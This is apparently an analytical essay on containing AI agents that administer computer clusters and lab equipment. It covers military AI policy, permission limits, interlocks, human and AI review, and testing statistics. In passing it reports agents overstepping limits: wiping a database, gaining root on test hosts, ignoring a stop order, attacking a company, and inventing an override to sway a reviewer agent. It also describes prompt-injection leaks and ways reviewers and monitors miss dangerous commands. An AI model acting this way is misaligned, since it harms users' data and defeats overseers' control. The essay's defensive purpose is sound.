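The Trump administration argues that caution also carries military risks. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. It also wants to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Graham reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to demands to slow AI development.

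The argument has some force for computer administration, because a military that restores its networks in minutes has an advantage over one that takes hours. But the advantage depends on agents that repair more than they break and that an enemy cannot turn against it. A rival that deploys agents hastily may end up with worse networks. Stanley also worries that the department lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything. Harper reported that Stanley wants models of the right size and scope for each task. For many repairs, that could mean a small model or a conventional script.

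A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn that a rapid rewrite of the weapons directive could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

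One of Just Security's criticisms of the weapons policy is that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Similarly, only instructions would restrain an administrator's agent that had root access and was told not to use it. A changed instruction, a mistake or an attacker could lead the agent to use the account's full powers.

### Suppliers' limits on military use

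Another dispute is over whether the companies that make the models may restrict how the armed forces use them. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

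The Pentagon also sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The documents show that the Pentagon wanted the wording, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

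The case for "any lawful use" is that elected and military leaders, unlike companies, answer for the use of force, and that a supplier that withdrew its model during a war could leave soldiers without a system they relied on. The case for suppliers' limits is that developers know their models' weaknesses, and that the law may permit uses for which a model is still too unreliable. Both arguments are reasonable, but they mainly concern what the armed forces use AI for, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent a repair agent from wiping a server.

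Refusals matter more directly to an administrator's agent. An agent that refused a legitimate repair in a crisis could prolong an outage, but one that almost never refused might carry out a harmful command from a hijacked account. Refusals are weak protection anyway, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and did not stop for that reason.

NSPM-11 settles part of the dispute in the government's favour. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that national security staff depend on. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations links this requirement to the Anthropic dispute. The requirement makes sense for security, because an enemy who broke into the supplier could otherwise use its remote controls to shut the system down. But it also prevents the supplier from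 stopping a malfunctioning agent without government approval. An armed force that gives an AI agent administrative control therefore needs its own way to shut the agent down, and someone on duty at all hours with the authority to do so.

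## Limits that the agent cannot change

Shutting an agent down helps only if somebody acts before the harm is done. An agent can send hundreds of commands in an hour, so a facility also needs limits that work when nobody is watching. Du and colleagues start from the rule that staff should treat an agent that controls an instrument as a fallible operator, never as the safety system. Facilities already expect human operators to send some wrong commands, and they build equipment so that most of these do little damage. The same approach works whether an agent has made a mistake, obeyed planted text or pursued an unintended aim, because the limits act on the command regardless of why it was sent.

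### Why an instruction is not a limit

An operations team could write "never reinstall a storage server" in the agent's prompt, the text that tells it how to do its job. That instruction influences the agent's next command, but so do error logs, manuals and anything else the task brings in. Nothing checks the command against the instruction before it runs, so an agent that mistakes a storage server for an ordinary machine can still wipe it. Text planted in a log might also outweigh the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

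Good instructions are still worth writing because they probably reduce the number of bad commands an agent sends. A limit makes a bad command fail even when the agent sends it. A director can check for a limit by imagining the worst command the agent's account could send and asking what would stop it. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, there is no limit. Jason Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission, but the database still accepted its command to delete everything.

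### Safeguards from the equipment outward

The innermost safeguards are in the equipment. Du and colleagues want the firmware (the software built into a device) or the control system to enforce limits on a motor's travel and speed, on exposure to the beam and on forbidden combinations of settings wherever possible. A request outside the limits then fails before it reaches the hardware, regardless of who sent it. Even a reliable language model would be a poor substitute, because AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of control systems, as CISA and its partners caution. These limits don't stop harmful commands within the permitted range. For example, a motor may move to a position that was safe last week and hit a sample holder that staff installed this morning. The limits prevent little useful work, although an unusual experiment may have to wait while staff adjust them.

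The next limit is a gateway, a program on the network between the agent's computer and the control system. The agent can read only the named channels on the gateway's list, and can write only to those that staff have approved for writing. Du and colleagues consider this the most robust place to separate reading from writing, because no change to the agent's software can lift the restriction. The gateway does not stop a harmful value on a permitted channel unless it also checks values, and the agent can bypass it if the agent's computer has another route to the equipment. The gateway also slows the diagnosis of unexpected faults, because the reading that would explain a fault may not be on the list.

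An accelerator particularly needs a list of allowed channels because it is hard to divide into separate parts. The Advanced Photon Source's accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. The Osprey software checks each permitted write against such a list and against a limit for each channel.

With fixed procedures, the agent chooses a routine and supplies settings within bounds, and ordinary code decides the sequence of commands. This keeps the agent from improvising a sequence, such as opening a shutter before a detector is protected, but the agent can still run a sound routine at the wrong moment. The protection fails completely if the agent can also run scripts that connect directly to the control system, so Du and colleagues would require every script to use the same controlled tools. Facilities can also divide the tools among several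 agents. One X-ray analysis assistant at the Advanced Photon Source divides 60 tools among five specialized agents, and the agent that moves motors has no tools that could overwrite files. With fixed procedures, however, an agent can't do work that nobody has scripted, like the measurement at Berkeley.

Two careful operators can cause damage if they control the same instrument at once. A lock prevents this by letting only one controller send commands at a time. It should record who holds it, expire if the holder crashes, and let a human operator take it back.

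Many beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source get a similar effect from a program called the Bluesky Queue Server, which runs one operation at a time. During a scan, an agent can read a motor's position, but the server refuses any command to move the motor. Du and colleagues describe two gaps. The server cannot detect commands that bypass it, such as those from another program or from a person moving the motor by hand. And when no scan is running, the tool that connects agents to the server carries out commands immediately, so any human confirmation has to come from the agent's own software. The accelerator has no equivalent queue, and Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between two agents. This has caused no problems in practice so far because so few agents have write access. A drawback of locks is that agents have to wait, even if they find a fault in the middle of a long scan.

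On the computer itself, the agent should have its own account without administrator rights, in an environment that shows it only the files it needs. It can read its inputs, write to designated folders and connect to approved services, and the environment limits its memory and processing time. A misdirected delete command, like those on Harvard's cluster, would then destroy only the agent's own working files. The restrictions fail if staff configure them badly or if the agent finds a flaw in the software that enforces them, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained root access to the machines hosting their tests. The restrictions also hinder repairs, which often involve installing software or reading files that ordinary accounts cannot open.

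**Credentials.** Passwords and keys should stay with the tools that use them. For example, the agent asks a tool to query a database, and the tool logs in. The agent has no key to leak or copy into a shared file, and a thief who copies its files gets no lasting access. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the tool for as long as it is connected. Staff also have to spend time building a tool for each service, though using the tools hardly slows the agent.

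**Logs.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. The gateway and the tools should therefore record each command and its result, and send the record to another computer. Logs do not prevent harm, and are of little use if nobody reads them. They take up storage and staff time, and may contain confidential data that needs protection.

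Du and colleagues recommend these safeguards based on experience at one laboratory. They do not report how many bad commands the safeguards have stopped, or any trial with a deliberately hijacked agent.

### Why accounts end up with too much access

Most of these safeguards apply least privilege, which security specialists have recommended since the 1970s but organizations rarely achieve. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store code, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Agents also tend to use excess access. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

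Agents continue to have more access than a given task requires because their needs change from task to task. One common type of GitHub credential gives a coding agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one project takes only two read-only tools. An attacker reportedly exploited this excess access by planting an instruction in a public project, which led an agent to publish its user's private code. A credential limited to reading one project would have prevented the leak, but the user's next task might require changing code in another. Asking the user to approve each extension of access is a weak alternative, since users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests.

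Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold very little access by default and receive more for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner sets. A separate service would grant the temporary access, deduct it from a budget and withdraw it when the time runs out. In their example, permission to write uses three times as much of the budget as permission to read, and permission to administer uses nine times as much. The agent would see these amounts while planning and could choose an approach that uses less.

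The proposal would always forbid some combinations, mainly exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send information out, all in the same session. An agent that gave up its access to the sensitive data would still be treated as having it, because the model has already read the data. This rule would suit the invented cluster, where the repair agent has to read logs that any user can write to and so should never have both confidential files and a connection outside the university. The proposal is still a design, and nobody has yet shown how well it works.

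Permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for checking every action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start, and identifies limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A simple count is enough in some cases. If the program that reinstalls machines on the invented cluster allowed no more than 50 out of service at once, the agent could handle 35 faults a day but could not wipe all 2,000 machines in one burst. A real fault affecting 500 machines would then need a person. It is much harder to set a limit on an agent that reads a few harmless-looking records a day and gradually assembles something secret.

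### Permissions that last for one task

Organizations usually assign access by role, so an account has all the access a job might require. With task-scoped permissions, software outside the agent reads each new task, grants only the access the task needs, and withdraws it when the task ends. Doing this by hand for human staff would take far too long, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can process almost instantly.

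*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the idea on 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. The riskiest permissions counted for three points, the middle group for two and the safest for one, giving 31 points in total. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks to predict which permissions a task needed, and tested it on the other 100. The system granted a permission only if the department's role allowed it, the model predicted that the task needed it, and no fixed rule prohibited the combination.

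Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access held by an account with all 15 permissions. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%. This left just under five points of weighted access per task, of which about half a point was unnecessary. However, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should block fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it granted were needed. No setting met both conditions. At the same setting, a larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked 11% of tasks compared with the small model's 21%, but it granted nearly twice as much unnecessary access.

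Fixed rules and narrower permissions may help more than a better model. When Noyan used a fixed list to decide one permission, sending email outside the company, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks the model blocked fell from 21% to 18%. Much of the remaining excess came from overly broad permissions. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of that excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive records.

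The prohibited combinations of permissions added nothing while the model was working. With the model bypassed, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in a prohibited combination. It would therefore be better to block the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after the first, though Noyan did not test this.

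All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results do not show how the system would perform under attack. An attacker who could alter the task description could probably obtain extra permissions. The tasks were also office work, which differs from repairing computers, so the 23% rate may not apply to the invented cluster. If it did, about eight of the cluster's 35 daily repairs would lack a permission. But repairs are more regular than most office tasks, and a fixed rule could grant access to the one machine named in the fault report until the repair ends. The monitoring system would have to supply the machine's name, because a user could plant a false one in a log.

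### How much a separate interlock adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent requests a dangerous setting once in 1,000 actions, and that a separate interlock fails to block such a request once in 1,000 demands. Harm requires both failures:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

At 146,000 actions a year, the agent would make 146 dangerous requests a year, and one would cause harm about every seven years. Two fairly unreliable protections can therefore work well together. However, this estimate multiplies their failure rates, which is valid only if the interlock is no more likely to fail when the agent makes a dangerous request than at any other time.

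The benefit disappears if the agent can administer the interlock. A hijacked agent could switch it off before making the request, and so could an agent that mistook a working interlock for the fault it was supposed to repair. In the worst case, all 146 requests would cause harm.

A shared cause of failure is less obvious. The agent and the interlock might both rely on the same temperature sensor, so that a wrong reading leads the agent to request too much power and also keeps the interlock from tripping. Suppose that one in 100 of the dangerous requests has a cause of this kind. The chance of harm per action becomes:

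1/1,000 × (1/100 + 99/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/91,000

That is 11 times worse, or about 1.6 harmful events a year. An interlock that is ten times more reliable in other respects would reduce this only to about 1.5. A second sensor would help far more, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from the shared sensor.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an agent will get past an interlock. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, an agent that tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The control system should therefore limit how often an agent can send commands. If a dangerous request is refused, the system should also suspend the agent's access until a person has investigated the request.

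### What remains when the agent is an administrator

An administrator can remove almost any software limit on the computer it administers. If the director gives the agent an administrator account, the director can rely only on limits enforced outside that computer.

| Limit | What an administrator of the same computer could do | Where the limit needs to be |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted environment | Start programs outside it | In network equipment and storage servers that refuse the computer's requests |
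| Gateway or approved procedures | Add channels or procedures to the list | On a separate computer with different administrators |
| Lock | Release it or take it over | In the control system or the equipment |
| Credentials | Read them from memory or disk | In a separate service that issues short-lived ones |
| Logs | Edit or delete them | On a server that accepts new entries but no changes |
| Hardware interlock | Possibly load new settings | In equipment that staff can change only on site |

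A separate computer is not enough if the agent can administer it too. Many clusters have a management system that installs software on every machine. If that system also manages the gateway and the log server, an agent that controls it controls them as well. The agent could also take control of them by resetting the passwords of the people who run them. The university would have to keep those computers and accounts out of the agent's reach and have someone maintain them by hand.

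An ordinary review of permissions can miss these indirect routes. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve someone else's access to it, and that several harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. On the invented cluster, an agent without root access might be allowed to edit the file in which the repair program looks up its approved procedures, and could then add a procedure that does anything. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can communicate directly or write something that another reads, then examining the links that cross important boundaries. The method is theoretical, and it finds routes that might be used, not evidence that anyone has used them. Staff could apply the same idea to ordinary programs by hand, working from a list of accounts.

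Blocking some of the seven cluster-wide changes a day from outside would also prevent the repair. The university can at least make those changes reversible. For example, the storage system could keep deleted files for a month, under settings that the cluster's administrators cannot change. That would not prevent the copying of confidential files.

### Capability and containment

Each command that an agent can carry out without anyone else's agreement may let it finish another task, but can only increase the worst harm it could do. Containment removes commands, so it reduces that harm but may also prevent useful tasks. A limit that reliably prevents a certain harm also prevents every useful task that needs the same command, unless something outside the agent can distinguish the harmful use from the useful ones.

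Narrow tools recover much of the lost usefulness because they can restrict a command by its target. Reinstalling a broken machine and wiping the storage server take the same command, but a tool can block that command on a list of protected machines. If the list is correct, the agent can still make every legitimate repair. In the invented count, 390 of the cluster's 400 daily actions need no more than read access, a pre-approved procedure or root access to one isolated machine. A real operations team would have to make its own count.

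Narrow tools also remain usable when the language model changes. At the Advanced Photon Source, Du and colleagues have repeatedly replaced the model and the software around it without altering the code that controls the instruments. Dozens of beamlines describe their equipment in the same standard form, so one set of tools can serve all of them. Sharing the tools spreads the work of writing and testing them, which is the main practical objection to narrow tools.

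The recovery is incomplete because some faults do not match any existing tool. Du and colleagues keep direct access to individual devices as an exception for diagnosis and setup, and an agent that uses it loses the protection of the narrow tools. In other cases, no list can separate useful commands from harmful ones. Opening a research group's folder to a new user may be what the group asked for, or may expose confidential data to a thief. The command, folder and account can be identical in both cases, and only somebody who knows what the group wanted can tell them apart.

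## When human approval helps

The main reason for keeping a human "in the loop" is that a person can sometimes tell a useful command from a harmful one where no fixed rule can. The phrase covers three arrangements. Under prior approval, the agent waits for a person to agree before it acts. Under supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt it. Under later review, a person examines the records and results after the agent has acted, perhaps the next morning.

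Software developers, who have used agents longer than most, mix all three. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result afterward.

Developers also tend to move from approving each action to supervising the agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent rather than neglect. However, the interruptions are weak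 evidence that supervisors prevent harm, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or to deal with an agent that was slow or doing too much.

### Matching oversight to the hazard

The right kind of human oversight depends on how fast an action takes effect and whether staff can undo it. Only prior approval can prevent harm that is immediate and permanent. Supervision can limit harm that builds up over minutes or hours. If somebody at Kyoto University had stopped the faulty backup program after one hour instead of 43, about 98% of the lost files would have survived, assuming the program deleted files at a steady rate. Review afterwards is enough for mistakes that staff can reverse, and is often the best way to find harm that is noticeable only across many actions.

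The table applies this to the four hazards on the invented cluster.

| Hazard | Prior approval | Supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reinstalls a storage server | Prevents it, if the reviewer can see what the machine is | Probably too late | Finds the loss, and backups restore most files |
| The agent sends confidential data outside | Prevents it, if the reviewer knows what the file contains | Too late | Finds the leak but cannot recall the data |
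| The agent relaxes a memory test | May fail, because the change looks harmless | Unlikely to notice | Best chance, by comparing test results over weeks |
| A thief uses the agent's account | Useless if the thief can bypass the approval step | May notice odd activity and close the account | Finds any accounts the thief left behind |

Supervision also needs a stop control that works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A supervisor should therefore be able to cut off the agent's account or network connection without the agent's cooperation. Even that may be too late to stop a physical action in progress, such as the sample injection at the self-driving laboratory.

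### Reviewing 400 actions a day

Suppose an administrator of the invented cluster needs three minutes to read a command, look up the machine and decide. Approving every action would then take:

400 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours a day

In this example, checking all 400 of the agent's daily actions would take administrators 7,300 hours a year, the work of roughly four full-time employees. If only the 5% of actions that nobody can undo need approval, the administrators check 20 a day, which takes one hour. Those 20 are seven changes that affect every user and 13 reinstallations that erase a disk that may hold the only copy of someone's results.

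If faults occur evenly through the day and night, about 13 of the 20 requests will arrive outside an eight-hour working day, so someone must still be on call at night. The university can reduce the number of calls by copying each disk before reinstalling the machine. The 13 reinstallations would then be reversible and no longer need approval, leaving seven requests a day, or 21 minutes of review.

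These savings depend on putting each action in the right class. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. When a rule forbade one kind of consequence, the model let through 14% of the tools that had it and wrongly blocked 4% of those that did not. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person reduced the share let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%. The table shows how these error rates would affect the invented cluster, with 20 irreversible actions a day.

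| Rule for approval | Actions reviewed a day | Review time a day | Irreversible actions a year that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 400 | 20 hours | 0 |
| Irreversible actions, sorted perfectly | 20 | 1 hour | 0 |
| Irreversible actions, sorted with 14% misses and 4% false alarms | 32 | 1 hour 37 minutes | 1,022 |
| The same, with uncertain cases sent to a person | 44 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 803 |

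Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so a model that sorts routine repairs may do better. But sorting errors tend to repeat, so if the model misclassifies one kind of action, actions of that kind may go unreviewed every time.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. Reinstalling a machine does no lasting harm if its disk is empty, so classifying the action requires checking the disk as well as the command. Reading a confidential file changes nothing and would probably count as reversible, but nobody can take the contents back once the agent has sent them elsewhere.

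Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the cluster would see about three irreversible actions a day. The estimate came from a language model that classified each action separately, so it could miss harm that several actions cause together. The cluster's rate may also be higher, because a repair agent erases disks more often than most agents do.

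### The Agriculture Department's objection

On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". He blamed cutbacks, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

The USDA's staff fell from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, according to inspector general's figures that Clayton (2025) reported in *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*. IPM Newsroom's *USDA lost 24,000 workers under Trump, hurting critical resources for farmers* put the total loss at 24,000.

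Rojas wants agents to do the work and then report back, which amounts to review afterwards. He would allow this only for agents with minimal privileges, in agencies that have good risk management, have analysed their networks and keep a buffer zone between their own systems and the outside. He also relies on continuous monitoring.

At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands it over remains responsible for what happens. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only specific models, so that it can trust their output, and monitors them continuously.

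*‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 agents were already running autonomously at the agency, which supplies the US armed forces.

Rojas is right that few facilities would have enough staff to approve everything, as the 20 hours on the invented cluster show. His argument is much weaker for the few actions that nobody can undo, because a later report cannot bring back erased data. Phogat's reply makes clear who is responsible but does not solve the shortage of reviewers. A facility that cannot staff one hour of approvals a day could bar the agent from taking those 20 actions. Its staff would then do them by hand, which would probably take longer than approving them.

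### How often people miss errors

Psychologists were studying overreliance on automation decades before language models could take actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

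The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for students without it. An aid can improve the overall result while making people worse at catching its mistakes. Skitka and her colleagues also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a two-person rule may not work on routine requests.

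Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Fatigue seems to have mattered, because the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

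In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most requests are harmless, so this is not necessarily careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they may think harder about a whole plan than about each step. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, so they had little to lose. Independent research still supports the same conclusion. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was deceiving them, and technical experts did worse than others on some tasks.

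People seem to do better when judging requests is their only job, though they still miss a lot. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some of these were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but they also included reading private messages.

Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the seven excessive ones. In a second group, an AI model screened the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The stricter participants had already blocked some actions with "never", which may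 explain part of the difference. Even so, an "ask first" policy only postpones a decision that "never" would settle.

Developers describe similar habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 56% said they would never grant an agent root access, so many do not rely on approval alone for the most powerful commands.

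Anthropic's results suggest that asking for approval less often may catch more dangerous commands. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests of a shift and 5% after that. Three reviewers who split all 400 daily actions would catch about 9.5% of the dangerous ones. If they saw only irreversible actions, and the sorter missed 14% of those, they would catch about 15% of the dangerous irreversible actions. Administrators who spend three minutes on each request should do much better than hurried testers, but nobody has measured by how much.

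### What the reviewer must see

Many approval requests do not contain enough information for a sound decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

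*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the reviewer can spot the problem only if they know what happened earlier.

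The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests when they saw a short description, 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. They approved 24% when software picked out the relevant log entries and stated their combined effect.

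The last improvement could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large. However, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. Harmful requests are also much rarer in real work, so a reviewer there would probably be less alert.

Suppose the agent on the invented cluster mistakes a storage server for a failed machine and asks to reinstall it. The table uses invented details to compare two ways of presenting that request.

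| What the reviewer needs | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact low-level command | "Repair failed machine" | Reinstall machine 87 and erase all 12 disks |
| Predicted effect | "Returns machine to service" | Deletes 400 terabytes belonging to 31 research groups |
| Present state | "Machine not responding" | 310 other machines are reading from these disks |
| Way to undo it | Not stated | Restore from last night's backup, which takes three days and loses today's work |

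A reviewer could approve the poor version in good faith, but the useful one makes the mistake obvious within seconds. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that effective warnings interrupt people's work and are easy to verify.

Software separate from the agent should supply these facts, because an agent that has misidentified the machine will also describe it wrongly. The same software should run exactly the command the person approved and request approval again if any part of it changes. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another.

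The current state matters even more for physical equipment. A person approving a motor movement needs to know where the motor is and what staff have mounted in its path. Both can change while a request waits, so an approval should expire after a few minutes. The software should also check the state again just before acting, much as the proposed ALICE assistant would.

If the request includes no way to undo the action, the reviewer should first ask whether staff can create one, for example by copying a disk. The software that supports the reviewer can also fail. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to detect harmful sequences found 89% of the 120 violations in a test, so a reviewer who relied on it would have received no warning about the rest.

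### Using a second AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can check commands without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6% of them, and the check's success rate did not fall as sessions went on. It has also stopped real accidents at the company, including one in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and delete running training jobs.

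The check did less well on mistakes agents made in real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved.

Anthropic's counts also suggest, though from a small number of cases, that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people had refused only six of those (5%), compared with 137 (15%) of the 937 it blocked. If the failures were unrelated, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding these testers to the AI reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

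A reviewing model may share the agent's weaknesses and may also be swayed by its arguments. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to win another's approval. The second agent approved in 40% to 44% of the exchanges that contained a false claim, compared with 27% of those without one. In one exchange, the requesting agent invented an override from a data protection officer. The exchanges with false claims may have differed in other ways, so the false claims may not explain the whole gap.

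Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the reviewing model only the user's instructions and the agent's actions, not the agent's messages or anything the agent has read. The agent cannot argue for its actions, and text planted in a file does not reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also has less information for checking facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or guessed.

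An independent check needs independent evidence as well as a different model. If the cluster's inventory wrongly lists a storage server as an ordinary machine, any AI reviewer that relies on the inventory may approve wiping it. An ordinary program that checks on the other machines which disks they are using would catch the mistake.

An AI reviewer is most useful for the many actions that people have no time to check. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, which would mean fewer than two wrongly blocked actions a day on the cluster. Few of these should need human attention, because an agent can often find a safer way to proceed after a refusal. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that its AI reviewer blocked about 4% of the actions it checked, but users were interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes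 changes to live infrastructure themselves, and the cluster's seven daily changes to shared systems fit that description.

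## How much testing shows that failures are rare

Limits and reviewers stop only some of an agent's mistakes, so the director also needs to know how often the agent makes them. The most direct evidence that mistakes are rare is a long run of actions without harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every action has the same chance *p* of doing harm, and that no action affects another. The chance that one action is harmless is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* actions in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean run never proves that *p* is zero, but it makes large values of *p* implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value for which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

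(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table applies it to the invented cluster, where the agent takes 400 actions a day.

| Rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Time at 400 a day | Harmful actions a year at that rate |
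|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 days | 146 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 days | 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 750 days | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 20.5 years | 0.15 |

To show that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful, the agent would have to work for just over two years without doing any harm. Even then, it could average about 1.5 harmful actions a year, and any one of them could wipe the storage server.

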